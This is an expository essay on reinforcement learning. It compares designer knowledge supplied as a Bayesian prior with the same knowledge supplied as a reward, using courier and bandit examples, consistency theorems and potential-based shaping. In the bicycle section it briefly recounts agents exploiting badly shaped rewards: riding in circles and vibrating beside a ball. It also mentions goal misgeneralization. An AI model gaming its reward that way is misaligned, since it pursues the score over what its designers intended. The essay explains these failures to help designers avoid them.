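# Why an agent revises what it was given as a prior but keeps pursuing what it was given as a reward

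## Priors, rewards and the two ways to give an agent knowledge

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do by trial and error, and a number called the reward measures its success. The agent's designer usually knows something useful about the task beforehand. The designer can supply that knowledge as a belief, which sets what the agent expects before it has any experience, or as a reward, which sets what the agent pursues. The two may produce identical behaviour at first. But if the knowledge is wrong or goes out of date, experience usually corrects the belief over time, while the reward continues to direct the agent's behaviour.

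The running example is a courier robot that carries parcels every morning from a depot to a railway station, either over the bridge or through the market. Its designer wants short trips and knows from living in the town that the bridge route takes ten minutes on average and the market route twelve. Then, without the designer's knowledge, roadworks begin on the bridge and the average for that route rises to fourteen minutes.

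### An agent with a score and an agent with beliefs

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used textbook, describe the first kind of agent in their opening chapter, *Introduction*. At each step the agent is in some state (the courier stands at the fork with a parcel), takes an action (bridge or market) and receives a reward (say, minus one point for every minute on the road). Its policy is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The book's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, defines that total as the discounted return:

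G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The value of a state, or of an action in that state, is the return the agent can expect from there on. The agent receives rewards directly but has to estimate values, and it keeps revising those estimates as it gains experience.

A Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, with a probability for each. The probabilities it starts with are its prior. Every hypothesis also implies how probable a given observation would be if that hypothesis were true, and this figure is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, which serves in turn as the prior for the next observation. For a hypothesis H and data D:

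P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

One agent can have both a posterior that describes the world and a reward that ranks what might happen in it.

Take some invented figures for the courier. The designer gives it a prior of 0.9 that the bridge is clear and 0.1 that roadworks have slowed it. A trip of more than twelve minutes happens one time in five if the bridge is clear and four times in five if it is not. One slow trip brings the probability of a clear bridge down from 0.9 to 0.69, a second to 0.36, a third to 0.12. Once that probability falls below one half, the expected time over the bridge exceeds the market's twelve minutes, so two slow mornings in a row are enough to send the courier through the market. (This assumes that the prior left some room for roadworks and that the courier keeps making trips that bear on the question.)

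### The same hint as a reward

Suppose the designer instead expresses the hint as a bonus of five points for every trip over the bridge, on top of the minus one point a minute. Before the roadworks, the bridge scores −10 + 5 = −5 and the market scores −12. Afterwards, the bridge scores −14 + 5 = −9 and the market still scores −12. Even if the courier is almost certain of the roadworks and knows exactly how long the delay is, it will still take the bridge and lose two minutes every morning, because it chooses only by score and the bridge scores three points higher.

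The reason is visible in the rule by which a Bayesian agent chooses. Given a reward function R and data D, it takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(H | D) · E[return under R | H, a], summed over the hypotheses H.

The data change the first factor, the probabilities of the hypotheses, and leave the reward function R unchanged. A slow trip is more likely if the bridge is blocked than if it is clear, so observing one can shift probability between those two hypotheses. In the standard set-up, "a bridge crossing is worth five points" is a criterion for comparing actions, not a hypothesis, so a slow trip has no likelihood under it and no observation counts against it.

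The courier may still learn about its reward. It might not know about the bonus at first and learn from experience that the bridge is worth five points, but it cannot learn that five points are too many. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* builds in this limit by placing the computation of reward outside the agent, since the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. A designer could depart from this standard set-up and have the agent treat the stated reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. The agent could then use evidence to revise its view of what the reward should be.

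How much a fixed reward keeps evidence from changing an agent's behavior depends on what is rewarded. Sorg's (2011) doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, describes two extremes. At one extreme, the reward is 0 for each action that a chosen policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. An agent that maximizes this reward will follow the policy whatever it learns about the environment. At the other extreme, the reward is 1 for being in a goal state and 0 everywhere else. Any policy might then be the best one, depending on how the environment works, so what the agent learns about the environment determines what it does. The courier's bonus adds some of the first kind of reward to the second, and the amount matters. If the bonus had been below two points, the roadworks would still have led the courier to go through the market.

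Sutton and Barto advise designers to put knowledge about how to achieve a goal into the initial policy or the initial value estimates, rather than into the reward. In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them even if it loses the game.

### Why a designer might want two rewards

Designers depart from this advice all the same, and often with good reason, because real agents are limited. Sorg separates the designer reward, by which the designer judges the agent's behaviour, from the agent reward, which the agent itself maximizes. The optimal reward problem is the task of choosing the agent reward whose pursuit yields the most designer reward:

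R\* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The designer gives an agent G a reward function R and places the agent in an environment M. The agent's interaction with M produces a history h of observations and actions, and U(h) is the return of that history under the designer reward. E averages this return over chance, and argmax selects the R in the candidate set 𝓡 with the highest average. If 𝓡 includes the designer reward, the selected R does at least as well on average as the designer reward would.

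Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the same problem in evolutionary terms. Reproductive fitness replaces the designer's return and is averaged over a distribution of environments. They expect the reward to capture what holds across all those environments, and the learned values to capture what is peculiar to the agent's own.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture that the agent reward needs to differ from the designer reward only when the agent is limited, since an agent without limits does best by pursuing the real aim. They measured how much a different reward helps limited agents. One of their test worlds has three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The designer reward counts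 worms eaten. In one version, the agent cannot see the worm until it stands on it and keeps no record of which corridors it has just searched. With the designer reward alone, it ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate about 600. The researchers then searched for a better agent reward and found one that put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the agent had not taken recently. With this reward, the agent ate about 7,450 worms per 100,000 steps. An agent that could keep track of the corridors it had searched ate about 11,500.

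The extra reward for neglected actions also helped when the agent could see the worm but could plan only a few moves ahead. It sometimes helped as much as planning two moves further. At eight moves, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, it made no difference. In another world, the agent's model of a dark room was wrong because its sensor could not distinguish the room's two squares. A reward with a penalty for places the model predicted badly raised the agent's intake from about 14 to about 90 worms per thousand steps, nearly as many as the best route around the room allows. A short lifetime, like a weak model, can make the best agent reward differ from the designer's. In a fishing task in Sorg, the best agent reward sometimes favoured the food that the designer valued less, because the agent had no time to benefit from learning to get the other.

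Most of these worlds are tiny, and Sorg and colleagues built them to expose one limit at a time. But they also found a gain on Acrobot, a standard problem in which the agent has to swing up a two-jointed arm. The experiments show that a deliberately "wrong" reward can be the right one to give, but not how often a designer could find it without an extensive search.

R\* fits a particular agent in a particular environment, or distribution of environments, and this matters for the asymmetry. The designer uses knowledge of M to search for R\*, but the agent receives only the result. If an engineer later gave the half-blind forager a camera that showed where the worm was, the forager's beliefs about the worm would improve at once. But its reward would still weight neglected actions almost seven times as heavily as food, and nothing it saw through the camera could change those weights.

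### Reward, learned value and apparent goal

When people talk about what an agent "wants", they conflate its reward function, the values it has learned and the goal an onlooker would infer from its behaviour. Only the reward function is fixed in the way just described.

Learned values do respond to experience. In Q-learning, the method behind several of the experiments in this literature, the agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and after every step it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just received:

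Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. Each of the courier's trips is complete in itself, so the last term drops out. With the bonus in place and α at 0.1, the courier's estimate for the bridge starts at −5, goes to −5.4 after one typical trip during the roadworks, and ends up near −9. The estimate has correctly fallen by four points, but the courier still takes the bridge because the updates changed only the estimate, not the bonus it predicts.

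Singh and colleagues make the same distinction in animals. They match the reward function to primary rewards, which evolution has wired in, and learned values to secondary rewards, which motivate an animal because they predict primary ones. A secondary reward loses its effect unless it is often paired again with the primary reward it predicts. But the chance to explore keeps motivating an animal without such pairing, and psychologists took this as a sign that curiosity is not merely a learned association with food.

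The goal is harder to infer from behavior. A courier that crosses the bridge every morning may seem to have crossing bridges as its goal, and a bonus for crossing would explain that. But a courier scored only on minutes would behave the same way for a while if its estimate of the bridge route dated from before the roadworks, though further trips would correct the estimate. Or the courier might run on a neural network that was trained when the bridge was always quicker and that no longer learns. Its policy might simply be to head for the bridge, even though no one ever rewarded crossing bridges as such. Inspecting the reward function would not reveal this kind of failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, in which a system that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

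### The claim and where its parts come from

The claim to test is that a mistaken hint tends to lose its influence as evidence comes in if the agent received it as a prior, but tends to keep its influence if the agent received it as a reward, even after the agent's beliefs about the environment have become accurate. There are exceptions, since an agent can be too sure of its prior to learn, and some reward bonuses cancel out.

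In the work on optimal rewards, neither Singh and colleagues nor Sorg and colleagues compare a reward with a Bayesian prior. Singh and colleagues come closest. They observe that an agent's initial value estimates are eventually "learned away", whereas the rewards behind curiosity last as long as those behind hunger. They accept the textbook's advice against putting prior knowledge in rewards as a sound warning to someone who writes rewards by hand, but their own search found reward functions that carry prior knowledge and improve results. They also quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that attaching utility to intermediate acts such as eating gives an evolutionary advantage when a creature lacks a perfect prior understanding of the world. In that case a reward substitutes for a missing prior, but the argument explains only why the substitution helps, not what happens when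 the environment changes.

Sorg gives a single agent both a posterior and a bonus proportional to the posterior's variance, a measure of how unsure the agent still is. The formula for the bonus never changes, but the bonus generally shrinks as the agent learns. This complicates the claim, because a fixed reward can respond to evidence if the designer defines it in terms of the agent's own uncertainty.

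*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compares storing knowledge in a reward with storing it in a policy. Knowledge in a reward transferred better to environments with changed dynamics and to different kinds of learning agent, but it affects behaviour more slowly because the agent must first learn from the reward. These results suggest that a reward's persistence is an advantage as long as what it rewards is still worth pursuing.

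The idea that an agent revises its priors comes from Bayesian statistics, and the idea that it keeps pursuing its rewards rests on reinforcement-learning theory. Research on trained neural networks extends the second idea to goals that nobody specified, though what persists in those networks may not be a reward.

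## A false hint given first as a prior and then as a reward

The courier gives up a false belief after two slow mornings but keeps pursuing a false reward indefinitely. The example doesn't show how the loss from each mistake grows, but we can calculate this exactly in a simpler problem, the two-armed bandit. An agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and each arm has its own fixed probability of giving 1.

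The agent knows that arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, but it doesn't know the probability for arm B. The designer believes that B's probability is 0.8 and wants to tell the agent. B's probability is actually 0.3, so each pull of B yields 0.2 less on average than a pull of A.

### The hint as a prior

The usual prior for an unknown rate is a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, α and β, count imaginary pulls, α that gave a reward and β that did not. The agent estimates the rate as α/(α + β), and adds one to α after each real pull that gives a reward and one to β after each that does not. The designer chooses Beta(16, 4), which has a mean of 0.8 and weighs as much as 20 observations. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, call α + β the strength of the belief. They also note that an agent that began with all rates equally likely would need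 α + β − 2 real pulls to reach the same belief.

The agent is greedy, meaning that it always pulls the arm with the higher estimate, and it starts with B. If B pays at exactly its true rate, the estimate after n pulls is

(16 + 0.3n) / (20 + n)

This reaches 0.5 at n = 30. The agent then switches to A for good, and by that point the false hint has caused a total loss of 30 × 0.2 = 6.

Real payoffs come in streaks, so the number of pulls before the agent changes arms varies. It changes once failures outnumber successes by 12, which cancels the prior's surplus of 16 over 4 (a tie goes to A). The excess of failures grows by 0.4 per pull on average, so the mean is 12/0.4 = 30 pulls, the same as before, with a standard deviation of about 12.5. An unlucky agent may need fifty or sixty pulls, but it eventually changes arms with probability 1.

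### The hint as a reward

Now let the designer express the same belief as a bonus. B's supposed advantage over A is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the designer adds 0.3 to the agent reward for each pull of B. The bonus stays constant, and the agent takes it at face value. (A bonus that shrank as the agent learned, or an agent that treated the bonus as evidence of what the designer wanted, would be a different case.)

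Suppose this agent already knows B's true rate. It values a pull of B at 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and a pull of A at 0.5, so it pulls B and loses 0.2 in designer reward each time, or 200 over 1,000 pulls. More experience cannot help, because the agent has nothing left to learn about either arm.

A bonus below 0.2 does no lasting harm, since it leaves B's total below 0.5 once the agent knows the rate. It can still delay the correction. If the designer adds a bonus b on top of the Beta(16, 4) prior, the agent abandons B only when its estimate has fallen to 0.5 − b, which on the expected path takes

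20 · (0.3 + b) / (0.2 − b) pulls.

That is 30 pulls without a bonus, 80 with a bonus of 0.1 and 180 with a bonus of 0.15. As b approaches 0.2, the number of pulls grows without limit.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reports a lasting error of this kind in a trained system. The agent had ten pulls on two arms, one paying 0.1 and the other 0.9, in random order. It was a neural network that an outer training process adjusted over many such games. In one version, the outer process received a bonus for every pull of whichever arm had paid first. That arm is usually the better one, so the hint is sound on average. But whenever the 0.1 arm paid first, the agent could earn the highest total by continuing to pull it, whatever it paid afterwards. Training settled on an agent that stayed too long with the first arm that paid and never reached the best achievable score. With the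 same count rewritten as a bonus that cancels out over time, training went faster and the error did not occur.

### How strong a prior can be

The number of pulls, thirty here, depends on the strength of the prior. If a prior with mean 0.8 counts as k observations, and the n pulls that follow average 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.5 when 0.8k + 0.3n = 0.5(k + n), which gives n = 1.5k. Over those pulls the agent loses 0.3k in expected reward.

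| Hint about B | Pulls of B before changing to A | Loss over 1,000 pulls | Loss over 10,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Beta(16, 4) | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Prior Beta(160, 40) | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Prior Beta(1600, 400) | 3,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Bonus of 0.3 | never changes | 200 | 2,000 |

For an agent with only 1,000 pulls to make, the prior worth 2,000 observations does as much damage as the bonus. An observer who saw only the pulls could not tell the two agents apart, though their estimates differ. After 1,000 pulls, the agent with the strong prior has lowered its estimate of B from 0.8 to 0.63, and the estimate is still falling. The agent with the bonus estimates B at 0.3 but pulls it anyway. The difference between priors and rewards therefore affects the agent's choices only over a long enough run, and how long depends on how confident the designer was in the prior.

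### When the evidence outweighs the prior

Statisticians call the general result posterior concentration, or posterior consistency. Joseph Doob proved the first version in 1949 with little more than a sketch, and Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies the full proof. Let θ\* be the true value of some unknown quantity θ, such as B's rate, and let X₁, X₂, … be independent observations that depend on it. Then for any margin ε, however small,

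P( θ is within ε of θ\* | X₁, …, Xₙ ) → 1 as n → ∞.

This holds with probability 1 for every θ\* in some set with prior probability 1, provided no two values of θ give the same distribution of observations.

The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian agent cannot expect its estimate to rise or fall, because the estimate already includes any change the agent expects. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Under mild conditions a martingale converges, and this one converges to the estimate the agent would make from infinitely many observations. Those observations would determine the frequencies behind them, and also θ if each value of θ implies different frequencies.

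The Bernstein–von Mises theorem adds a rate for well-behaved models with a fixed number of parameters. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the best-fitting value, its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the prior's influence disappears. In the bandit, if the agent kept pulling B, the prior would make its estimate too high by 10/(20 + n) on average. After 1,000 pulls that is about 0.01, which is less than the chance error of about 0.014 in the observed frequency, and it keeps shrinking faster than the chance error does.

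Agents that start with different priors therefore converge on the same beliefs as they see more of the same data, provided neither prior rules out the truth. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives this result from Doob's theorem. But agents with different bonuses may share every belief and still pull different arms.

The bandit agent with the Beta(16, 4) prior corrected itself because its prior left room for the true rate, different rates predicted different payoffs, and it kept pulling B for as long as it overestimated B. Doob's theorem guarantees learning on a set of hypotheses with prior probability 1, so on a finite list it covers every hypothesis with positive probability. Over a continuous range, each exact value has probability zero, and the theorem does not identify the values at which learning may fail, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a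 Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) describes as its major drawback. Schwartz (1965) gave a result for individual values that requires the prior to put positive probability on every neighbourhood of the truth, where distributions count as near if they are hard to tell apart using data. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), Doob's result may be enough for a Bayesian, but a frequentist needs strictly more, because a frequentist wants a guarantee for whichever value is true. A Beta prior such as the designer's meets both requirements on the prior, because it puts some probability on every interval of rates between 0 and 1.

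### Where more pulls do not help

Learning fails most simply when the prior gives the true value a probability of zero. Suppose the designer is so sure of the hint that the prior gives probability 1 to a rate of 0.8. Every other rate then has a prior of zero, and under Bayes' rule it stays at zero whatever the data. Doob's theorem still applies, but only trivially, because it promises learning on a set of prior probability 1, and that set now contains only 0.8. Miller grants that the theorem is of little use with such a prior and replies that a designer can choose a better one. With a finite number of parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, learning can fail only on a set of parameter values with measure zero.

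An agent can learn the true rate if its prior gives that rate even a tiny probability, but not if the prior gives it zero. Suppose the prior gives a one-in-a-million chance to a rate of 0.3 and the rest to 0.8. On the expected path, each pull multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by about 1.8, so the two hypotheses are level after 24 pulls. Beta(16, 4) required 30 pulls because it allows rates such as 0.7 or 0.6, which can explain the early failures better than 0.8 does. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic, and called this Cromwell's rule.

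A false hint can also survive because no observation can count against it. Suppose the designer collects the payoffs and the agent sees only a counter. Either B pays 0.3 and the counter is accurate, or B pays 0.8 and the counter registers three payoffs in eight. Both hypotheses predict that the counter will advance on 30 per cent of pulls. If the prior favours the faulty counter by nine to one, the odds are still nine to one after a million pulls, so the agent still estimates B's rate at 0.75 and still pulls B. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) connects Doob's theorem to the ability of unlimited data to separate the hypotheses completely, and includes an example in which the data lack this ability and the theorem fails.

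An agent's hypotheses may also exclude the truth. Banihashem and colleagues call such beliefs misspecified and cite economics literature on people who decide rationally based on them. Suppose the agent considers only two rates for B, 0.8 and 0.55, when the true rate is 0.3. Neither fits the data, but 0.55 fits less badly, so within a few dozen pulls the agent is almost certain that B's rate is 0.55. It prefers B to A forever and loses 0.2 per pull, exactly as it would with the bonus. Although the agent updates correctly, more data cannot move its estimate below 0.55, because it considers no lower rate.

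Misspecification matters most for an agent in a changing environment. Suppose the designer's hint was initially true, B's reward rate was 0.8 for the first 1,000 pulls and then dropped to 0.3, and the agent's model assumes constant rates. At the drop, the agent's belief is approximately Beta(816, 204). It needs another 1,530 pulls to bring its estimate down to 0.5, forgoing 306 units of reward. Its accurate experience, pooled on the assumption that nothing changes, now acts as a prior worth 1,020 observations. The courier recovered quickly from the roadworks because one of its hypotheses was that the bridge had slowed down. An agent that expects rates to drift can also recover faster by giving old pulls less weight.

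### A false prior that the agent never tests

In all these cases the agent kept pulling the arm it was wrong about. If the prior instead underestimates an arm, the agent may never pull it. Suppose B truly pays 0.8, but the designer believes it pays 0.2 and supplies the prior Beta(4, 16). A greedy agent compares 0.2 with A's 0.5 and pulls A. A's payoffs carry no information about B, so the estimate for B stays at 0.2 however long the agent plays. The agent loses 0.3 per turn, or 300 over 1,000 turns, which is more than it lost because of the false bonus.

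Here the asymmetry between priors and rewards can reverse. If the designer had instead attached a penalty of 0.25 to B, an agent that knew B's true rate would value it at 0.55, choose it over A and lose nothing. This agent knows something that the agent with the false prior doesn't, and a greedy agent with the penalty and no knowledge of B might also avoid B. But that difference in knowledge matters here, because a pessimistic false prior keeps the agent away from the evidence that would correct it, whereas an optimistic one leads the agent to that evidence.

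Bad luck can have the same effect without a false hint. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) points out that if one arm has a fixed, known reward and the agent's choice depends only on its current posterior, the agent never leaves the known arm once it chooses it. Suppose an agent considers all rates for B equally likely and tries B first because the arms tie at 0.5. It abandons B as soon as failures outnumber successes, which happens in one run out of four even if B's true rate is 0.8. With a Beta(16, 4) prior, a true hint in this case, failures would have to lead by 12, and the chance of that is below one in ten million. The strength of the prior, which causes a loss of 6 when the hint is false, therefore protects the agent from a bad start when the hint is true.

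Mark Sellke proved a general theorem about this kind of lock-in, and Banihashem and colleagues give his proof. Take two arms with rates between 0 and 1 and a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior is correct, in the sense that chance really does draw the rates from it. If the prior mean of arm 1 exceeds that of arm 2 by Δ, then with probability at least Δ the agent never tries arm 2. The argument uses the martingale property again:

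- Let Z be the agent's current estimate of arm 1's advantage. Z starts at Δ, and its average over all possible histories stays at Δ.
- The agent first tries arm 2 when Z has fallen to zero or below, so histories in which it does so add nothing positive to the average, if one stops the clock at that moment.
- Histories in which the agent never tries arm 2 must therefore supply the whole of Δ. Since Z cannot exceed 1, their combined probability is at least Δ.

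With prior means of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent ignores the second arm forever with probability at least 0.1. When A's rate is known and B has the prior Beta(4, 16), the theorem gives a lower bound of only 0.3 on the probability that the agent ignores B forever, but that probability is 1 because A's payoffs never change the estimates. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) adds that for independent priors with positive density, the expected loss grows in proportion to time.

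Giving the agent data at the outset reduces the danger only slowly. Banihashem and colleagues show that when the two arms have similar rates, the chance that a greedy agent never chooses the better arm is at least of the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of free samples of each arm. A hundred times as many samples lower this bound only tenfold. Their results also cover Bayesian agents whose Beta beliefs are unrelated to the true rates. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that even when pulls of one arm are informative about others, in some problems a greedy learner has a constant chance of becoming permanently stuck on a "decoy" arm.

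### Why the best possible planner may not look

A greedy agent may fail to explore because it ignores the value of information, but a Bayes-optimal agent, which accounts for that value, may also choose not to explore. It plans through its own future learning and picks the strategy with the highest expected total reward under its prior. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed with a guaranteed meal. One time in ten, a nearby bush holds better food, but the trip uses energy and delays eating. If the caterpillar discounts the future steeply enough, its optimal strategy is to stay on the weed and never find out whether the bush is better.

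In the bandit, the probability under Beta(4, 16) that B's true rate is higher than A's is about 0.0022, or one in 450. Suppose an oracle offered to tell the agent B's true rate. The agent would change arms only in that rare case, so the information would raise its expected payoff by about 0.000076 per turn, or less than 0.08 over 1,000 turns. A single pull of B lowers the expected payoff for that turn by 0.3 and reveals far less than the oracle would. So with 1,000 turns ahead, the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls B, and the same holds for any lifetime shorter than about 3,970 turns. The agent forgoes 300 in payoffs without making any reasoning error, because never pulling B is the best strategy if it believes what the designer told it.

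This result depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reviews results by Rothschild, by Banks and Sundaram, and by Brezzi and Lai, who showed that an agent with discounted rewards can play optimally for ever and still fail to identify the better arm. Kelly proved that without discounting, the corresponding optimal rule does lead to complete learning. With the Beta(4, 16) prior and a discount rate γ of 0.99, the calculation above favours not testing B on the first turn. The agent then learns nothing about B, so the same holds on every later turn.

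The most extreme example concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent whose prior gives positive probability to every computable environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that even an agent with such a prior may never unlearn a false hint. This refuted a conjecture, recounted in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), that AIXI would always end up acting optimally. The paper constructs what it calls a dogmatic prior, which can favor any computable policy, however foolish. This prior gives most of its weight to environments that behave normally while the agent follows the policy but give no reward ever again once it departs from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, these environments predict the same observations as their harmless counterparts, so its belief in the punishment never weakens. The agent departs from the policy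 only if it expects so little reward from following it that, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, it has little to lose. The effect is close to that of Sorg's reward for obeying a fixed policy, but it comes from a belief instead of a reward.

The remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs justify. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws a rate for each arm at random from its posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names this method as a way to alleviate AIXI's problem. With the Beta(4, 16) prior, a draw for B exceeds 0.5 only about once in 450 turns, so the agent waits that long on average before it first tries B. A designer could instead make the agent pull B every twentieth turn. If B really pays 0.8, the agent needs 20 such pulls on average to raise its estimate to 0.5. It then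 changes to B after about 400 turns, losing around 114 instead of 300. If B really pays 0.2, the same rule loses about 15 over 1,000 turns. An agent that puts the odds against B at 450 to 1 would reject this rule, but a designer with any doubt about the hint would probably adopt it.

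## The bicycle that rode in circles and rewards that cancel out

The hints in the bandit did harm because they were false, but a true hint can also do lasting harm if the designer turns it into the wrong kind of reward. This happened with a simulated bicycle in the late 1990s.

### A reward for getting nearer

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a learning agent that had to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. Balancing alone was hard to learn. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998; Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") describes an agent that learned only to balance. It sensed the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each moment it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far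 to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

An agent that rides this badly will rarely reach a distant goal by chance, so a reward for arriving gives it almost nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is shaping, a term from animal training. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an animal learning to press a lever that releases food. The trainer can feed the animal whenever it comes closer to the lever, rather than wait for it to press the lever by accident. Laud regards rewards as a natural way to pass on a designer's prior knowledge, because every reinforcement-learning agent already learns from them.

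Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts that it could collect unlimited reward this way without reaching the goal.

The designers knew that a position nearer the goal is better because less of the journey remains, but they rewarded the act of approaching it rather than the position itself. On a circle ten metres across, with the goal outside it, each lap brings the bicycle ten metres closer to the goal and then takes it ten metres away again. The agent earns the reward for the first half of the lap, loses nothing for the second, and can start over. More practice would only have made it better at circling, because it had no mistaken belief about the goal for experience to correct. Laud's version of the animal example avoids this problem because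 the trainer also penalizes a step away from the lever.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* mentions a similar case, a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate.

### Two bonuses in a corridor

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this sort to the form of the bonus and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a score φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

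F(s, s′) = γ·φ(s′) − φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount rate. A move to a state with a higher potential generally earns a positive bonus, and the move back costs about as much.

To see what this does over a whole journey, add up the discounted bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T·φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)·φ(s_(T−1))]

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a folding telescope to

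γ^T·φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

If the journey ends in a state with potential zero, or goes on forever with bounded potentials, only −φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change that number, because it depends only on where the journey began. Every policy's expected return from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so adding the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

A corridor of five squares, numbered by their distance from a goal at square 0, illustrates the difference. The agent starts at square 4, reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the game, and γ is 0.99. The simple bonus, like the bicycle's, gives 1 point for each step nearer the goal and nothing for a step away. The potential-based bonus uses φ = −(distance), so a step from square 4 to square 3 earns 0.99·(−3) + 4 = 1.03, and the step back earns 0.99·(−4) + 3 = −0.96.

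| What the agent does from square 4 | Reward for the goal | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 9.70 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| Steps to 3 and back once, then walks to the goal | 9.51 | 4.86 | 4.00 |
| Steps between 4 and 3 forever | 0 | 50.25 | 4.00 |
| Stays on square 4 forever | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

With the simple bonus, stepping back and forth forever earns a total of 50.25 points, while walking straight to the goal earns 13.64. Even on square 1, the agent does better to turn back, because entering the goal earns 11 points and ends the game, while turning back and then stepping back and forth forever earns 49.75. With the potential-based bonus, all four courses of action earn the same 4 points in bonuses, so their totals differ only in the reward they earn for the goal.

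A single loop from square 4 to square 3 and back earns 1.03 − 0.99·0.96 = 0.08 points, which compensates the agent for delay. An agent that returns to square 4 after two steps still has 4 points of bonus ahead of it, but they come two steps later and are worth only 3.92. Without discounting, the loop would earn nothing.

The derivation does not require a good potential. If the designer thought the goal was at the other end of the corridor and set φ = +(distance), every course of action from square 4 would earn a total bonus of −4 points, and walking to the goal would still be best. The courier's bonus can also be rewritten in this form. With a potential of 5 on the bridge, 0 elsewhere and no discounting, the courier would gain five points on riding onto the bridge and lose five on riding off. The gain might attract it at first, but once it had also learned about the loss, it would choose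 the twelve-minute route through the market over the fourteen-minute route across the bridge.

But a potential that depends only on the state cannot express every hint. The two-armed bandit has only one state, so a potential-based bonus would be the same for both arms and could not favor either. Researchers have since extended the idea to bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history, as Lidayan and colleagues did when they rewrote their count of pulls so that it cancelled out.

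*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged (apart from rescaling all the rewards). Another kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, as the courier's would have been at less than two points.

### A bonus that acts as a starting estimate

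Because a potential-based bonus cancels out, it leaves the best policy unchanged. While an agent is still learning, the bonus has the same effect as a change to its initial estimates, as Wiewiora (2003) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The paper compares two Q-learners, one that starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the bonus F, and another that starts with Q₀(s, a) + φ(s) and receives no bonus. Wiewiora proves that if both agents go through the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

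The proof is short. Each update changes an estimate in proportion to its error. For the agent with the bonus, the error is

r + [γφ(s′) − φ(s)] + γ·max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a).

The second agent has no bonus, but its estimates are higher by φ. Its error is

r + γ·max [Q(s′, b) + φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + φ(s)].

Since φ(s′) is the same for every action b, it can come out of the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. So if the estimates differ by exactly φ before an update, they still do afterwards. Since they differ by φ at the start, they always differ by φ.

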